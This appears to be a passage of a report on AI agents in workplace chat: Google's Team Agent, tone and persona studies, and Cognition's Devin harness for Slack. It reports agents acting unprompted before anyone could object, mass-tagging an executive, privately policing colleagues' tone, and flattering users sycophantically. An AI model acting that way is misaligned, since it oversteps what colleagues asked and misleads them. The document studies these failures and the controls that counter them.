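Team Agent's emoji reactions could discourage colleagues from helping each other, even though a reaction seems the least intrusive thing an agent can add to a channel. People use emoji to show that they have seen a message or are dealing with it. One participant said that when someone asked for help in a thread and the agent responded, colleagues assumed the problem was being handled and said nothing. The participant called this a "bystander effect" and complained that the agent was not helping at all.

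This makes a badly judged reaction worse than silence, because the question looks taken. A colleague who might have answered may leave it to the agent, and the person who asked may wait for help that nobody intends to give. A team could avoid this by having the agent react only when it has started on a job and remove the reaction if it gives up. Colleagues would also need to know what the emoji means.

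Some evidence from outside Google suggests that treating AI as a colleague weakens people's sense of responsibility. *職場將AI當「隊友」反而誤事？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a study in *Harvard Business Review* that compared calling an AI system a "teammate" with calling it a "tool". When it was called a teammate, people caught 18% fewer errors and felt 9% less personally responsible, and the share who passed doubtful work on to someone else rose by 44%. Checking an AI's work is different from answering a colleague's question, but in both cases people may do less because they believe the AI is doing it.

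### Feeling watched, and moving elsewhere

Several participants felt that the agent was watching them, and one compared it to "big brother". The researchers pointed out that it collected and stored data in much the same way as the company's email and chat systems. But those systems don't comment on what they contain, while an agent that joins conversations and privately messages people about their tone keeps reminding them that it reads everything. One participant felt a need to be "super positive all the time" to avoid another complaint from the agent.

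Some people moved their conversations away from the agent. One described discussing hiring in a side chat that it could not see. Another, who had valued the team's candour and felt that the agent's presence undermined it, moved to private chats to keep some independence. Moving a hiring discussion is sensible when nobody can be sure what an agent will repeat, but colleagues outside the side chat miss the discussion.

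One participant suspected that the whole team was using its chat less, but the researchers did not measure this. *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026), a study of software teams, found no significant link between how far teams had adopted AI and how often their members coordinated. Teams that used more AI also had less fragmented communication. But that study looked at AI use in general, and a programmer who uses an AI tool alone does not expose colleagues to an agent that reads their chat.

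An experiment at the University of California, Irvine, came closer to the situation in Google's teams. *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that Nia Nixon and colleagues had 33 small groups of students discuss a mountain rescue in a shared chat for about 18 minutes. In 16 of the groups, one of the three members was an AI posing as a fellow student. It talked more than anyone else in every group and contributed the least new information. The two students in these groups responded less to each other and felt less like they belonged than students in all-human groups did.

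This supports the idea that an agent can change how people treat each other, and the difference was present from the start of the discussion. But the AI ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025, and was one of three members of a student group with a single task. The effect could be much weaker in an established team where the agent is one of twenty members, or stronger if the agent is there every day.

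### What the agent did well

One participant called Team Agent a lifesaver. It kept track of projects whose details changed often, took over administrative work and identified related projects. In one case, an engineer sent a technical lead a design document, but the message got lost in the chat. A month later, the lead asked the agent for a good design document. It returned that one, and the lead approved it.

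The agent had the same access to documents here as when it cited stale notes, but this task depended much less on unwritten knowledge. Somebody had asked for a document, so a reply was clearly welcome. The lead could judge the result and decided whether it was current. In the failures, the agent had decided that itself and acted on it before anybody could object.

The agent's unprompted work also succeeded sometimes. It found a bug in a way that one participant said no human would have tried. The same participant complained that its unprompted work also filled documents with mistaken comments. Turning off all unprompted activity would have prevented those comments, but nobody would have thought to ask the agent to look for the bug.

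### Autonomy in steps

The researchers concluded that an agent should start with little freedom and gain more as it proves reliable. Several participants had reached the same view from their experience with new colleagues. A junior employee gets easy tasks first, and harder ones after doing those well. Team Agent had all its powers from the start. One participant said that it "hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space", and another learned early not to trust it and ignored it after that.

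Some teams created the steps themselves. One treated the agent as a new hire and gave it small jobs in the team's own chat, where colleagues could correct its mistakes before anyone else saw them. Another used it only in contained settings where errors did little harm. Another participant proposed letting the agent act only on request until people trusted it, and unprompted after that.

People who had chosen to experiment with the agent were patient with its faults, and one compared it to a puppy that nobody trusts yet. A participant who felt that the agent had been "thrust upon us" resented nearly everything it did unprompted. The researchers therefore recommended that each team decide whether to have an agent. However, patient people may have been more likely to volunteer, so letting a reluctant team decide would not necessarily make its members like the agent more.

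Participants noticed two weaknesses in the comparison with a new employee. One is that an agent's abilities can be more uneven than a person's. A person who is excellent at one part of a job is rarely hopeless at the rest, so success at easy tasks is some evidence about harder ones. Team Agent could be very good at debugging and still get "all the social norms wrong", so a good record in finding bugs gives little reason to let an agent mediate between colleagues. It would be safer to grant autonomy separately for each kind of action, such as commenting on documents, tagging people or proposing meetings.

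People are also less patient with an agent than with a junior colleague. They take the time to explain things to a new employee who needs help, but when an agent needs help, one participant said, they ask why it isn't bringing any value. An agent that starts with small jobs may therefore seem useless before people have had a chance to trust it.

The study does not specify how good a record should be before an agent moves up a step. Suppose an unwanted message does four times as much harm as a wanted one does good. An agent's unprompted messages then do more good than harm only if more than 80% of them are wanted. To be 95% confident that an agent meets that threshold, a team would need to see 14 wanted messages in a row, because an agent that was right exactly 80% of the time would manage that only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044). This calculation assumes that the messages are independent.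 The 16 tags for the vice-president all came from one misunderstanding, and a run of successes can likewise depend on one lucky assumption.

An agent that may reply only when asked also gets no practice at judging when to speak unprompted. It could send its unprompted messages to one volunteer for a few weeks, who would mark the ones the team would have wanted, without interrupting anyone else.

A team also needs to be able to see and change what the agent may do. One participant told Team Agent to stop responding so much, and it agreed, but no one could find out what had changed in its memory or whether the change would last. Mistakes in documents were hard to undo because users couldn't easily separate the agent's edits from those made by people and reverse them. The researchers recommended giving agents their own permissions, marking their actions clearly and making them easy to undo.

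In October, two weeks after the study appeared, Google announced a commercial Gemini agent for work. Kurian (2026) told customers in *Gemini at Work 2026* that it would have the same memory, skills and controls in Gmail, Docs, Chat and Google's other office applications. Sood (2026) reported in *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* that the agent also works in Slack and Microsoft 365 and can carry out long tasks without constant input. At launch, only business customers in a private preview could use it.

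## How an AI colleague should sound: Google's friendly agent and a five-week student experiment

Google's developers told Team Agent to be friendly and sociable so that colleagues would treat it as a teammate, not just a tool. Some users trusted it more as a result, while others found its friendliness insincere. People who disliked one aspect of an agent's tone sometimes wanted more of another. One manager, for example, never wanted praise from an agent but could see the use of one that criticised managers.

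### The parts of tone

In one version of the Harlow story, Owen has just told Marta that the slides still show the old prices, but Jin uploaded a new version that morning. An assistant could post, "Jin updated the Harlow slides this morning, so the prices are current." Or it could post, "Great question, Marta! Owen is right that the earlier slides showed the old prices, but I'm happy to report that those prices have officially retired 🎉 Jin uploaded a new version this morning. Amazing work, Jin! Just shout if you'd like a summary of the changes."

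| Part of tone | In the longer message |
|---|---|
| Length | 45 words instead of 12 |
| Formality | Casual ("just shout") |
| Friendliness | Addresses Marta by name and offers more help |
| Humour | Prices that have "officially retired" |
| Praise | For Marta's question and Jin's work |
| Emoji | A party popper |
| Willingness to correct people | Calls Owen "right" before reporting that the slides have changed |

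The longer message would do little harm in a private chat, where Marta would be its only reader and could ask for shorter answers. In a channel of forty people, the extra 33 words take each reader about eight seconds at 240 words a minute, or five and a half minutes in total, and most of those readers have nothing to do with Harlow. The news about Jin's slides also comes after 25 words, so anyone skimming could miss it. And Jin may not want public praise for a routine job.

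The companies that run chat platforms give similar advice. Microsoft's *Building Agents for Teams* (2026) warns developers that a reply that helps one person may interrupt five others. Slack's *Agent design* recommends a more conversational style in private messages and minimal replies in channels. Slack's own style isn't strictly plain, though. Its sample reply for an image an agent can't read includes an exclamation mark, a camera emoji and a smiling face.

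### How much AI agents write in group chats

People in group chats write short messages. They averaged about 7 words in the human chat rooms that *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) set out to imitate with AI agents. The agents' instructions set a target of about 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) per message, and in one study also included examples of mistakes to avoid, such as long monologues.

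Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, measured what happens when models get no such instruction. They had 879 people, in groups of three, hold discussions of up to five minutes about how to divide money among charities. In the first experiment, three models took turns as facilitator with the same simple prompt. In the second, Gemini facilitated with two more detailed prompts, one for summarising the discussion and one for spotting problems such as agreement without reasons. Each group also had one discussion without AI.

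| Facilitator | AI messages per discussion | Words per AI message | AI's share of all words | Messages from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, simple prompt | 2.0 | 113 | 65% | 12.4 |
| GPT-5 mini, simple prompt | 5.1 | 114 | 85% | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, simple prompt | 6.1 | 88 | 82% | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summarising | 4.3 | 43 | 59% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, spotting problems | 3.9 | 31 | 48% | 14.0 |
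| None | 0 | – | 0% | 15.0 |

The people wrote 9 to 11 words per message. Reading everything Gemini wrote when given the simple prompt would have taken them more than two of the five minutes.

They nevertheless preferred Gemini and GPT to Haiku, which wrote the least. In the second experiment, they preferred having a facilitator to having none, although facilitation did not significantly increase agreement. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but differences in how often people spoke did not shrink. Some objected to how much the AI intervened. The most common request about the summarising version, made by 71 people, was for it to interrupt less.

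A team's ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether an agent leaves people enough room to contribute. Parisi and colleagues suggested that novelty may explain part of the preference. As in the Koala experiments, long messages also didn't interrupt anyone's other work.

Long messages are fairly easy to prevent. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. Four of the agents differed only in their personality files. One told to speak rarely but with certainty averaged 9 words per post or comment, and one built to explain things averaged 261. The choice of model had a smaller but still considerable effect. With the same personality file, GPT 5.4 averaged 96 words and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 216. Each setting had only one agent, and a forum invites longer messages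 than a work channel, but the differences are large enough to take seriously.

### One persona, opposite reactions

In interviews, Team Agent's users expressed strong opinions on both sides. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) quotes one participant who did not want a "beep boop type thing" and trusted the agent more because it seemed to understand its teammates as people. This participant's team had given it a name and female pronouns, and described it as having a "soul". Another participant thought people felt more connected to an agent with a personality.

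A third participant had "never imagined it was going to try to be my friend" and said that "no actual personal assistant is sending you emojis and maintaining your self-esteem." A fourth disliked the agent's emoji and its attempts to be funny, wanted an impersonal tool, and thought companion-like agents would be bad for society.

These reactions may depend partly on who chose the agent. The team that named it had made the persona its own, whereas the participant who didn't want a new friend also resented having the agent imposed on the team. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the participant who called Team Agent a lifesaver also said, "I don't want it to be excited for me or praise me."

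Praise was a particular problem because some users attributed it to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter and agree with people, rather than to appreciation. Their suspicion was reasonable, since praise conveys little if an agent would have given it to almost any work. Frequent praise had also put off one user of Koala II.

### Sarcasm, and comments on people's language

Team Agent tried to be funny but took other people's sarcasm literally. When it privately objected to the language and mood of one joke, another member of the team was "freaked" out.

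The participant who disliked the agent's emoji and humour also felt a need to be "super positive all the time". The agent's private messages about tone had pressured people to sound as cheerful as it did. Employees can ignore an emoji, but they are likely to change how they write if they expect a complaint about their tone.

Another team's engineering lead told the agent to "stop talking" in a team-wide channel. The agent replied privately that it appreciated the feedback but, as a team member, would prefer to get it "offline instead of saying in public to me". The lead was impressed and shared a screenshot with the group. A participant from that team concluded that the agent "has a feeling" and praised it for encouraging good behaviour.

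One private message about manners alarmed a colleague, and another delighted a colleague. The second message is harder to defend than its reception suggests. People avoid criticising colleagues in public to spare them embarrassment, but the message is not good evidence that the agent was embarrassed, because its developers had told it to act like a teammate. "Stop talking" was also an instruction about how much the agent should post. If the lead gives such instructions privately in future, colleagues who were equally tired of the agent won't know that anyone has dealt with the problem.

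Participants were more open to criticism of their work. One was glad when the agent privately pointed out that a piece of work had drifted from the team's plan. Another wanted it to challenge people as a good programme manager would, and not be "really deferential". But one participant thought only managers should give personal feedback. Another welcomed career advice from senior colleagues but would "really really dislike" it from an agent. The manager who didn't want praise thought it would be good for the agent to object if the manager behaved badly in the team chat and nobody else dared to speak up.

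The agent can judge work more reliably than manners. It can compare a design with a written plan and link to the plan, so the recipient can check the criticism. Judging a joke requires information about how these particular colleagues talk to each other, which Team Agent lacked.

### Five weeks with Alex Ivy

The Irvine group that ran the mountain-rescue experiment also tested how reactions to an agent change over several weeks. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) placed an agent called Alex Ivy in 17 teams of undergraduates on an education course. The analysis includes the 48 students who consented. Each week, the teams worked on problems in a chat of about ten minutes.

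The researchers randomly assigned nine teams to a "cognitive" agent and eight to a "supportive" one. The cognitive agent asked what-if questions when a group agreed too quickly, and brought up people the group had not considered. The supportive agent invited quiet members to speak and pointed out contributions others had passed over, but could not propose solutions or judge ideas. Software detected these occasions, controlled when the agent spoke, and held both versions to about 30% of the messages. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

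The supportive version of the agent often used exclamation marks, while the cognitive version almost never did. The cognitive version also asked more questions and used more than three times as many tentative words.

After each session, the students filled in a survey and recorded spoken reflections. The survey asked how helpful the agent had been and whether team members had combined ideas, built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements. The researchers also counted words of different types in the chats and reflections. To test the differences between the roles, they randomly shuffled the role labels among the teams 10,000 times and checked how often chance produced a difference as large as the real one.

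| Measure | Teams with the supportive agent, compared with the others | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Social words in replies to the agent | More, from the first session | 9.5% |
| Helpfulness of the agent | Lower in every session | Below 0.1% |
| Quality of the team's collaboration, as rated by students | Lower at first, higher by the end | 1.5% |
| Positive emotion words in reflections | Fewer at first, more by the end | 1.7% |
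| Words such as "teammate" in reflections | More | 2.0% |

Students with the supportive agent called it a teammate more often but found it less useful. In the reflections, some described it as an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Their use of the word "teammate" does not show that they accepted the agent as a colleague, since a student could also use it while complaining. But if a company asks employees only whether its agent feels like part of the team, they could say yes even if they find it unhelpful.

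The students based their helpfulness ratings on what the agent did. Teams rated it higher in sessions where it wrote more, and students who had trusted AI before the course did not rate it higher than the others did. Parisi and colleagues also found a preference for talkative agents, but in this experiment the software prevented the agent from dominating the discussion.

The supportive agent was also forbidden to help with the task, so its low ratings don't show that students disliked cheerfulness itself. An agent that wrote "Great point!" and then supplied a missing fact might have been rated much higher.

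The improvement in collaboration is harder to interpret. The agent may have gradually helped quiet students to take part, or the teams may have bonded over an agent they found annoying. The teams that rated it least helpful did tend to improve most (correlation 0.64), but with 17 teams, the researchers could not separate this pattern from the effect of the role. They also had no comparison teams without an agent.

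The study had other weaknesses. The researchers changed both versions after the first session, partly because students thought the agent contributed little. A technical fault spoiled the third session, and a sixth used a much longer task, so the main analysis covers only sessions one, two, four and five. Nixon and colleagues tested the patterns on the same data in which they had found them, so they called the tests robustness checks, not confirmation. But the two versions did swap places in the collaboration ratings over the weeks, so a company that tested them for one afternoon could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

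### Being friendly and correcting people

An agent that aims to please may avoid telling people they are wrong. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers had answers rewritten in a warmer style, with instructions to keep every fact, add little length and use no emoji. Models trained for warmth became less reliable and more sycophantic. In the longer Harlow message, the assistant likewise tells Owen he is right, when it would be more useful to tell him he is out of date.

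Making an agent argumentative can make people feel less safe speaking up. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) compared groups that included a supportive or a contrarian AI with groups made up only of people. The contrarian AI reduced this feeling of psychological safety, while the supportive one did not raise it above the level in the human groups. In another experiment, *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), contrarian AIs used more hostile and moralising language than supportive ones but did not differ significantly in how much they wrote, so keeping a contrarian agent's messages short would not make it pleasant to disagree with.

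Alex Ivy's cognitive version also challenged people, but it used questions and tentative wording, and students found it the more helpful of the two. In the Harlow channel, the assistant already has the answer, so it doesn't need to ask a question. It can correct Owen by saying "Jin updated the slides this morning", without commenting on him.

### Copying the group's style

An agent could in principle copy its colleagues' tone instead of choosing its own, but models copy too eagerly, at least in private chats. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) studied real conversations with ChatGPT in eight languages. For each type of word, it measured how much more likely a reply was to contain that type of word when the previous message did. In English, ChatGPT's score was about twice its users' for function words such as pronouns and articles, and three times theirs for common nouns. The users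 adapted to ChatGPT about as much as people adapt to each other.

Those conversations used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models, and a model that restates the question before answering would score high on nouns whatever its style. Copying a user's style is also harder in a group than in a private chat. If Marta writes formally and Jin jokes, an agent that copies whoever wrote last will change style from message to message, and both of them will see it.

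Copying human messages can also fail on the most obvious feature, length. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school pupils played a live group game in which AI players tried to pass as human. One model wrote each message and another rewrote it to match the human players' messages, but the AI players' messages still averaged 33 characters, compared with 9 for the humans. For a work assistant, a length limit may work better than imitation.

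### One neutral default, or a tone for each team

Qadri and colleagues concluded that no single persona is correct and that teams should set the tone themselves, within limits that guard against treating the agent as human. Their interviews partly support this, since no single level of friendliness would have satisfied everyone they spoke to. One participant proposed an organisation-wide code of conduct for agents that each team could adapt.

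However, everyone in a team's channel gets the same tone, even if they disagree about it. Suppose a cheerful message annoys each person who dislikes the style twice as much as it pleases each person who likes it. Cheerfulness then does more good than harm only if more than two thirds of readers like it. A team of friends might reach that share, but a company-wide channel probably would not, and nobody can assume that a team does without asking its members.

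Some evidence also suggests that people prefer a plainer style in general. *HumT DumT* (2025) measured how human-like AI responses sounded and found that the preferred responses were, on average, 4% less human-like and also less warm. The pattern held within every topic, though people preferred more human-like greetings. The difference is small and the responses were not messages in a work channel, so the finding supports starting with a neutral tone more than it supports banning personality.

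Microsoft takes the most cautious position among the makers in *When AI joins the team: Three principles for responsible agent design*. It says most agents need no added personality at work and should not simulate emotions with phrases such as "I'm proud of you". It allows more personality in agents for coaching or creative work, and says users should be able to adjust the tone or choose a neutral mode. Salesforce gave Slackbot one company-wide voice, "clear, concise and human", through instructions that most users never see.

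OpenClaw takes the opposite view of personality. In its *SOUL.md template*, the default personality file for its agents, it tells the agent to have opinions and find things amusing or boring, because an assistant without a personality is "just a search engine with extra steps". It also tells the agent to skip "Great question!" and not to be a sycophant, and it offers a prompt for sharpening the file that makes brevity mandatory. The makers disagree about character but broadly agree that an agent should be brief, and neither OpenClaw nor Microsoft wants it to gush.

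A neutral default that teams can partly change is probably best. In every channel, the agent should start with short messages, no routine praise and plain corrections. The developer has to ask for these explicitly, because most models are chatty and friendly unless told otherwise. A team that wants jokes, emoji or a name for its agent can then add them. But teams should not be able to switch off corrections of important errors, since the people who most want to do so may be the ones who need them. In private chats, the agent can follow individual preferences because only one person reads its messages.

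A team should try a friendlier tone for several weeks and ask separately whether the agent is useful and whether colleagues are working together better. It should also record any change of model during the trial, because the new model may write twice as much under the same instructions.

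## Devin in Slack: building silence into the software around the model

Even a short, plain message interrupts people if nobody needs it. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, spent a year cutting down on Devin's unneeded messages in Slack. *Devin's Slack Etiquette* (August 2026) prints the model's instructions and explains why the company also had to change the harness.

Devin writes, runs and tests code on its own machine in the cloud. When somebody mentions it in Slack, it reads the thread and the channel's recent messages, works on the problem and posts a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the thread. When the conversation goes quiet, Devin's machine saves its state and sleeps until the thread becomes active again. Devin doesn't ask for more work in the meantime. Teams can also let Devin watch a channel and start work unprompted, for instance when an engineer mentions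 errors from the billing service.

### Silence as the starting point

Whenever Devin starts working in Slack, it receives a standing instruction that begins "Silence is your default." The instruction warns that almost none of the channel's messages are for Devin, and tells it to reply only if it can add something that the thread doesn't already contain. This test is easier to check than "clear value", the one in OpenClaw's template, because the model can compare its draft with the thread. But it doesn't exclude every unwanted reply. In the Harlow thread, it would stop an assistant from repeating that the slides show the old prices, but not from offering to update them, because the offer would be new.

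The instruction also includes the claim that an unnecessary reply "costs more than any number of skipped messages". Taken literally, this would put Horvitz's threshold for speaking at a probability of 1, and Devin should never post anything unprompted. Cognition can't want that, because it sells Devin's unprompted investigations. The sentence is probably there to counteract a habit of answering. It doesn't specify how sure the model should be before it replies, so the threshold in practice depends on how a particular model interprets the sentence, and may change when Cognition switches models.

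### Why "only when needed" was not enough

Devin gives every message in its own application its full attention, even when several colleagues are taking part, but most messages in a Slack thread are between people. Cognition therefore adds a note to each Slack message the model has to consider. The note tells Devin to think about whether the person might be talking to someone else and to contribute only if needed. Cognition revised the wording a few times.

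According to Cognition, "only when needed" doesn't settle close cases, and a model trained to answer questions tends to respond in them. Suppose an engineer writes under one of Devin's pull requests, "Does this cover mobile too?" The question could be for Devin or for the colleague reviewing the change. Devin can answer, so a reply seems needed. If Devin first considers who the question is for, it has a reason to wait for the reviewer.

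The habit comes from training. Nama and colleagues point out that developers usually train models to produce the best response to a prompt, which assumes that some response is warranted. This gives a model a lot of practice at choosing between answers, but little at deciding whether to answer.

Their own tests show that an instruction can achieve little. They told models that had not yet had any special training to exercise restraint while others were talking, and to output a single character to stay silent. GPT-4o-mini still spoke at 26% of the moments that called for silence, GPT-4.1-mini at 44% and Llama-3.3-70B at 75%. This was partly because the prompt also allowed the models to speak whenever there was "a natural opening". But with the same prompt, Qwen3-8B never spoke at all. These models are old now, but wording that restrains one model may still silence another or have no effect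 on it.

Waiting a little before deciding whether to speak may not help much either. When Wang and colleagues let newer models see the next five messages before each decision, the share of contributions that came at a point some participant considered ideal rose only from 19.0% to 22.4%.

Another approach is to train the model to stay silent. *DiscussLLM* (2025) trained a model to produce either a helpful reply or a special silent token. It also tested a separate classifier that triggered a second model only when it judged a reply warranted. Nama and colleagues' results favour separating the decision from the writing. Their larger open models missed about half the occasions for a reply when trained only to signal "speak" or "silent", but 74% to 79% when also trained to write the reply. Cognition describes no such training. It worked on the prompts, the harness and its use of Slack's programming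 interface, so it can switch to another underlying model without retraining.

Gumloop, another company whose agents work in Slack, uses a rule that needs no judgement from the model. According to Gumloop's *Why Does My Agent Respond to Every Message in a Slack Thread*, an agent set to answer everything starts replying only when mentioned after three people have posted in a thread. It announces the change and never switches back in that thread. The rule is predictable, but once Marta, Owen and Jin had all posted, the agent could no longer tell them unprompted that the slides were already up to date.

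Cognition's note could become a distraction if a copy stayed with every message. The note is 27 words long, and the typical message in Wang and colleagues' chats had 10, so a thread of 47 typical messages would hold 470 words of conversation and 1,269 words of identical warnings. The harness therefore supplies the note with the message under consideration and doesn't let old copies build up in the context, the text that the model reads before each decision.

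### Letting the agent finish without a report

Even with better prompts, Devin kept posting unnecessary messages because of a rule in the harness. In its own application, Devin has to report back before it can go to sleep, which suits somebody who has given it a job and wants to know how it went. In Slack, the rule forced Devin to write something even when it had correctly concluded that nobody needed it, so anyone who saw only the messages would have blamed the model's judgement.

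Cognition changed the harness so that Devin can finish its work in Slack without saying anything. OpenClaw allowed the same thing, either with a reserved piece of text or by keeping the model's final output private.

Devin's reports were once part of its appeal. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, an early outside test, described using Slack to watch Devin think through problems, which was designed to feel like chatting with a colleague. Someone who has just given Devin a task may enjoy following its work, but in a busy channel the constant updates also reach people who never asked for it.

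### "Be quiet" as a command

People sometimes want Devin to stop responding, regardless of its instructions. The harness treats messages such as "be quiet", "stop" and "shut up" as commands, and stops passing the thread's messages to Devin until somebody mentions it again. When a user asked Google's Team Agent to respond less, it only agreed to do so. Muting Devin doesn't depend on the model remembering the request.

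Cognition's *Slack*, a page of its user guide, lists other commands for finer control.

| Command in the thread | Effect | What brings Devin back |
|---|---|---|
| `mute` | Devin sees no further messages in the thread | `unmute` or a mention |
| `(aside)` | Devin ignores that one message | Nothing; it sees the next message as usual |
| `sleep` | Devin goes to sleep | Any message in the thread |
| `archive` | Devin goes to sleep and the session moves to the archive | A mention in the thread |

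The `(aside)` command marks a message as not meant for Devin. Colleagues can use it to discuss Devin's work in the same thread without getting a reply from Devin, but they have to remember to type it.

Because Devin treats ordinary words as commands, an engineer who writes "stop" to a colleague might mute it by accident. Nobody may notice, because a muted agent looks the same as one with nothing to add. Mentioning Devin unmutes it and should also let it catch up, because since 17 June 2026 a mention in a thread has included the earlier messages, according to Cognition's *Recent Updates* (2026). The reminder about muting arrived as a separate message until 1 July, when Cognition moved it into a footnote.

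### A dozen messages about one flaky deploy

When about a dozen related messages about a flaky deploy (a release of new code that fails some of the time) appeared in a channel that Devin was watching, the first version started a dozen investigations, each in its own thread. Each session may have decided reasonably, since it had a report of a fault and no sign in its own thread that anyone was dealing with it. But it had no information about the eleven other sessions doing the same job. Every's agents had duplicated each other's specifications for the same reason, and an instruction to speak only when needed would not have helped in either case.

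Cognition's solution was to give every watched channel one long-running triage agent, which keeps a list of open issues in a shared file called a scratchpad. The agent decides whether each message reports a new problem, describes a symptom of one already on the list, or needs no action. Cognition found that most messages needed no action. These invented messages show how the sorting works.

| Message | Decision | Result |
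|---|---|---|
| "The staging deploy just failed" | New problem | The agent lists it and starts an investigation |
| "Is anyone else's deploy stuck?" | Already tracked | The agent links it to the first thread |
| "Mine failed twice, then worked" | Already tracked | The agent links it to the first thread |
| "Checkout is showing the wrong currency" | New problem | The agent starts a second investigation |
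| "I'm getting coffee while this runs" | Nothing | No message |

The number of investigations now depends on how many problems there are rather than how many people mention them. The triage agent can make some mistakes and still greatly reduce that number. If it mistook one in ten of the eleven follow-up messages for a new problem, the flaky deploy would start about two investigations on average instead of twelve.

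The opposite mistake could be more serious. If a separate fault begins during the deploy trouble, the agent may file it as another symptom, and then no investigation starts. People are unlikely to notice this mistake, as with a missed reply. A wrong entry in the scratchpad can also mislead the agent about every later message on the subject.

The scratchpad also lists who is responsible for which part of the code. Cognition's *Auto-triage* explains that the triage agent starts separate agents to investigate, which read the list, tag the right person and update the list if someone replies that a problem isn't in their area. When Google's Team Agent tagged a vice-president in 16 bugs, such a list could have prevented some of the tags if someone had corrected the first one before the agent made the rest.

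A simpler safeguard is to limit how often Devin can start. Cognition's *Automations* gives the example of ten runs an hour, to keep a noisy channel from starting dozens of sessions. With the flaky deploy, this limit would have cut twelve investigations to ten and then blocked any investigation of a real new fault for the rest of the hour. The limit caps spending but doesn't filter out duplicates. Teams can still choose an automation that starts a new session for every matching message, which Cognition calls the most common kind, so the original failure remains possible without the triage agent.

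Cognition advises starting with a channel for bug reports rather than a general engineering one. More of the messages in a bug report channel call for an investigation, so the same error rate produces fewer unwanted investigations. Good results there would not show that Devin can handle a general channel, where people discuss a wider range of topics.

### Reactions, threads and quoted replies

Devin uses emoji reactions in place of messages such as "on it" and "done". In a watched channel, the harness adds 👀 to every message Devin picks up. Devin removes the emoji once it has results to report or decides no action is needed. A thumbs-up means Devin has acknowledged a message, and 💤 means its machine has gone to sleep. Teams can add their own signals. At Cognition, a ticket emoji means Devin has opened a ticket for a new bug.

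Microsoft's guidance for Teams agents, published on 13 August 2026, recommends almost the same signals. In its example, somebody mentions an agent and asks for the latest sales report. The agent reacts with 👀 straight away and replaces it with ✅ when the report is ready.

In Microsoft's example, the eyes mean that the agent has accepted a person's request. Devin's eyes appear before any model has read the message, so they show only that the software has received it. Cognition says they mean "On it", which is wrong for every message that turns out to need nothing. Until Devin removes them, a colleague who could have helped may hold back, as happened with Team Agent's reactions. It would be safer to add the eyes only after the triage agent has decided to investigate, even if they then appeared a little later.

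Reactions can also become noise. On 12 June, Cognition restricted Devin's sleep and archive emoji to messages that explicitly told it to sleep or archive, because the emoji had been cluttering other status messages.

The harness also forwards people's reactions to Devin's session, so a colleague can give a bad answer a thumbs-down without writing a correction that might prompt another reply.

Microsoft also recommends threads and quoted replies. If somebody starts a code review in a channel, the agent should post its findings in the thread, where everyone else can ignore them. A quoted reply repeats the message it answers, which helps when the question is ten messages old or the agent has spent hours on the task. Devin needs quoted replies less because it normally answers in the thread containing the request. However, some of the groups that tested Koala II found that threads don't suit everyone.

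The guidance covers how an agent should reply in much more detail than whether it should. It mentions the decision to stay quiet but offers no method for making it. Its three code samples run when a message arrives, and each one posts a reply or adds a reaction. They are only short demonstrations, but if a developer copied one into an agent that receives every message, the agent would respond to everything.

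### A channel of its own for a long task

Threads became awkward when Devin worked for hours. Cognition gives the example of a session buried in a thread with 47 replies. Cognition and Slack developed dedicated "code channels", which *Slack Code* (Steigman and Bowman, 2026) announced on 20 August as a way for a whole team to work with an agent, instead of one person prompting it in a private tab.

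Devin can create such a channel itself when a task in a thread grows large enough, or a user can ask for one with the command `!new`. The channel shows whether Devin is working, blocked or finished, and collects its pull requests, plans and recordings. People can also open a log of Devin's actions. Slack's chief product officer, Jaime DeLanghe, told the podcast Chain of Thought that a code channel winds down when the task is done, so it doesn't clutter people's sidebars permanently.

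Cognition's current guide says that every message in a code channel goes to Devin without a mention, so the presumption of silence no longer applies there. This makes sense, as it did in Mintlify's #ask-ai channel, because people join to work with the agent. But engineers in the channel will also talk to each other, so Devin again has to work out who each message is for. When asked how several people could steer one agent at once, DeLanghe said that a team's culture becomes critical.

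Moving the work also means that replies in the old thread no longer reach Devin. The thread keeps its history and shows a notice with the new location, but a colleague who misses the notice and asks a question there will get no answer, and could easily mistake this for Devin's usual silence.

Some of Slack's launch partners doubted that they needed code channels. DeLanghe recalled them saying that their agents already shipped code in Slack, and that working with an agent should be no different from working with a person. DeLanghe did not name these partners, but thought they underestimated how far ahead of other users they were.

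### Did people trust Devin more once it spoke less?

Cognition says it was surprised to find that people trusted Devin more once it stopped talking. One-off questions turned into threads in which several colleagues steered the work, and Slack became the main way Cognition's own staff use Devin. The company gives no figures and doesn't explain how it measured trust. The claim also suits its sales pitch. When code channels launched, eCommerceNews New Zealand quoted Cognition as arguing that agents earn their place on a team by knowing when to contribute and when to stay out of the way.

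The claim is plausible, because a quieter agent's messages can be worth reading more carefully even if its work is no better. In the imaginary channel of 200 messages a day, cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% would raise the useful share of the agent's posts from about a third to about four fifths.

But Devin changed in many other ways over the same year. It started faster, began to record videos of its tests and received more of each thread as context. Cognition suggested in its February release notes that a faster start would build trust by letting people see Devin's output immediately. Any of these improvements could have led people to give Devin more work, and more use doesn't necessarily mean more trust.

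Studies of other agents give mixed support for keeping them quiet. The groups that returned to test Koala II liked that it was quieter, though it had also improved in other ways. The students who worked with Alex Ivy rated it more helpful in sessions where it wrote more, but they had no other work for it to interrupt.

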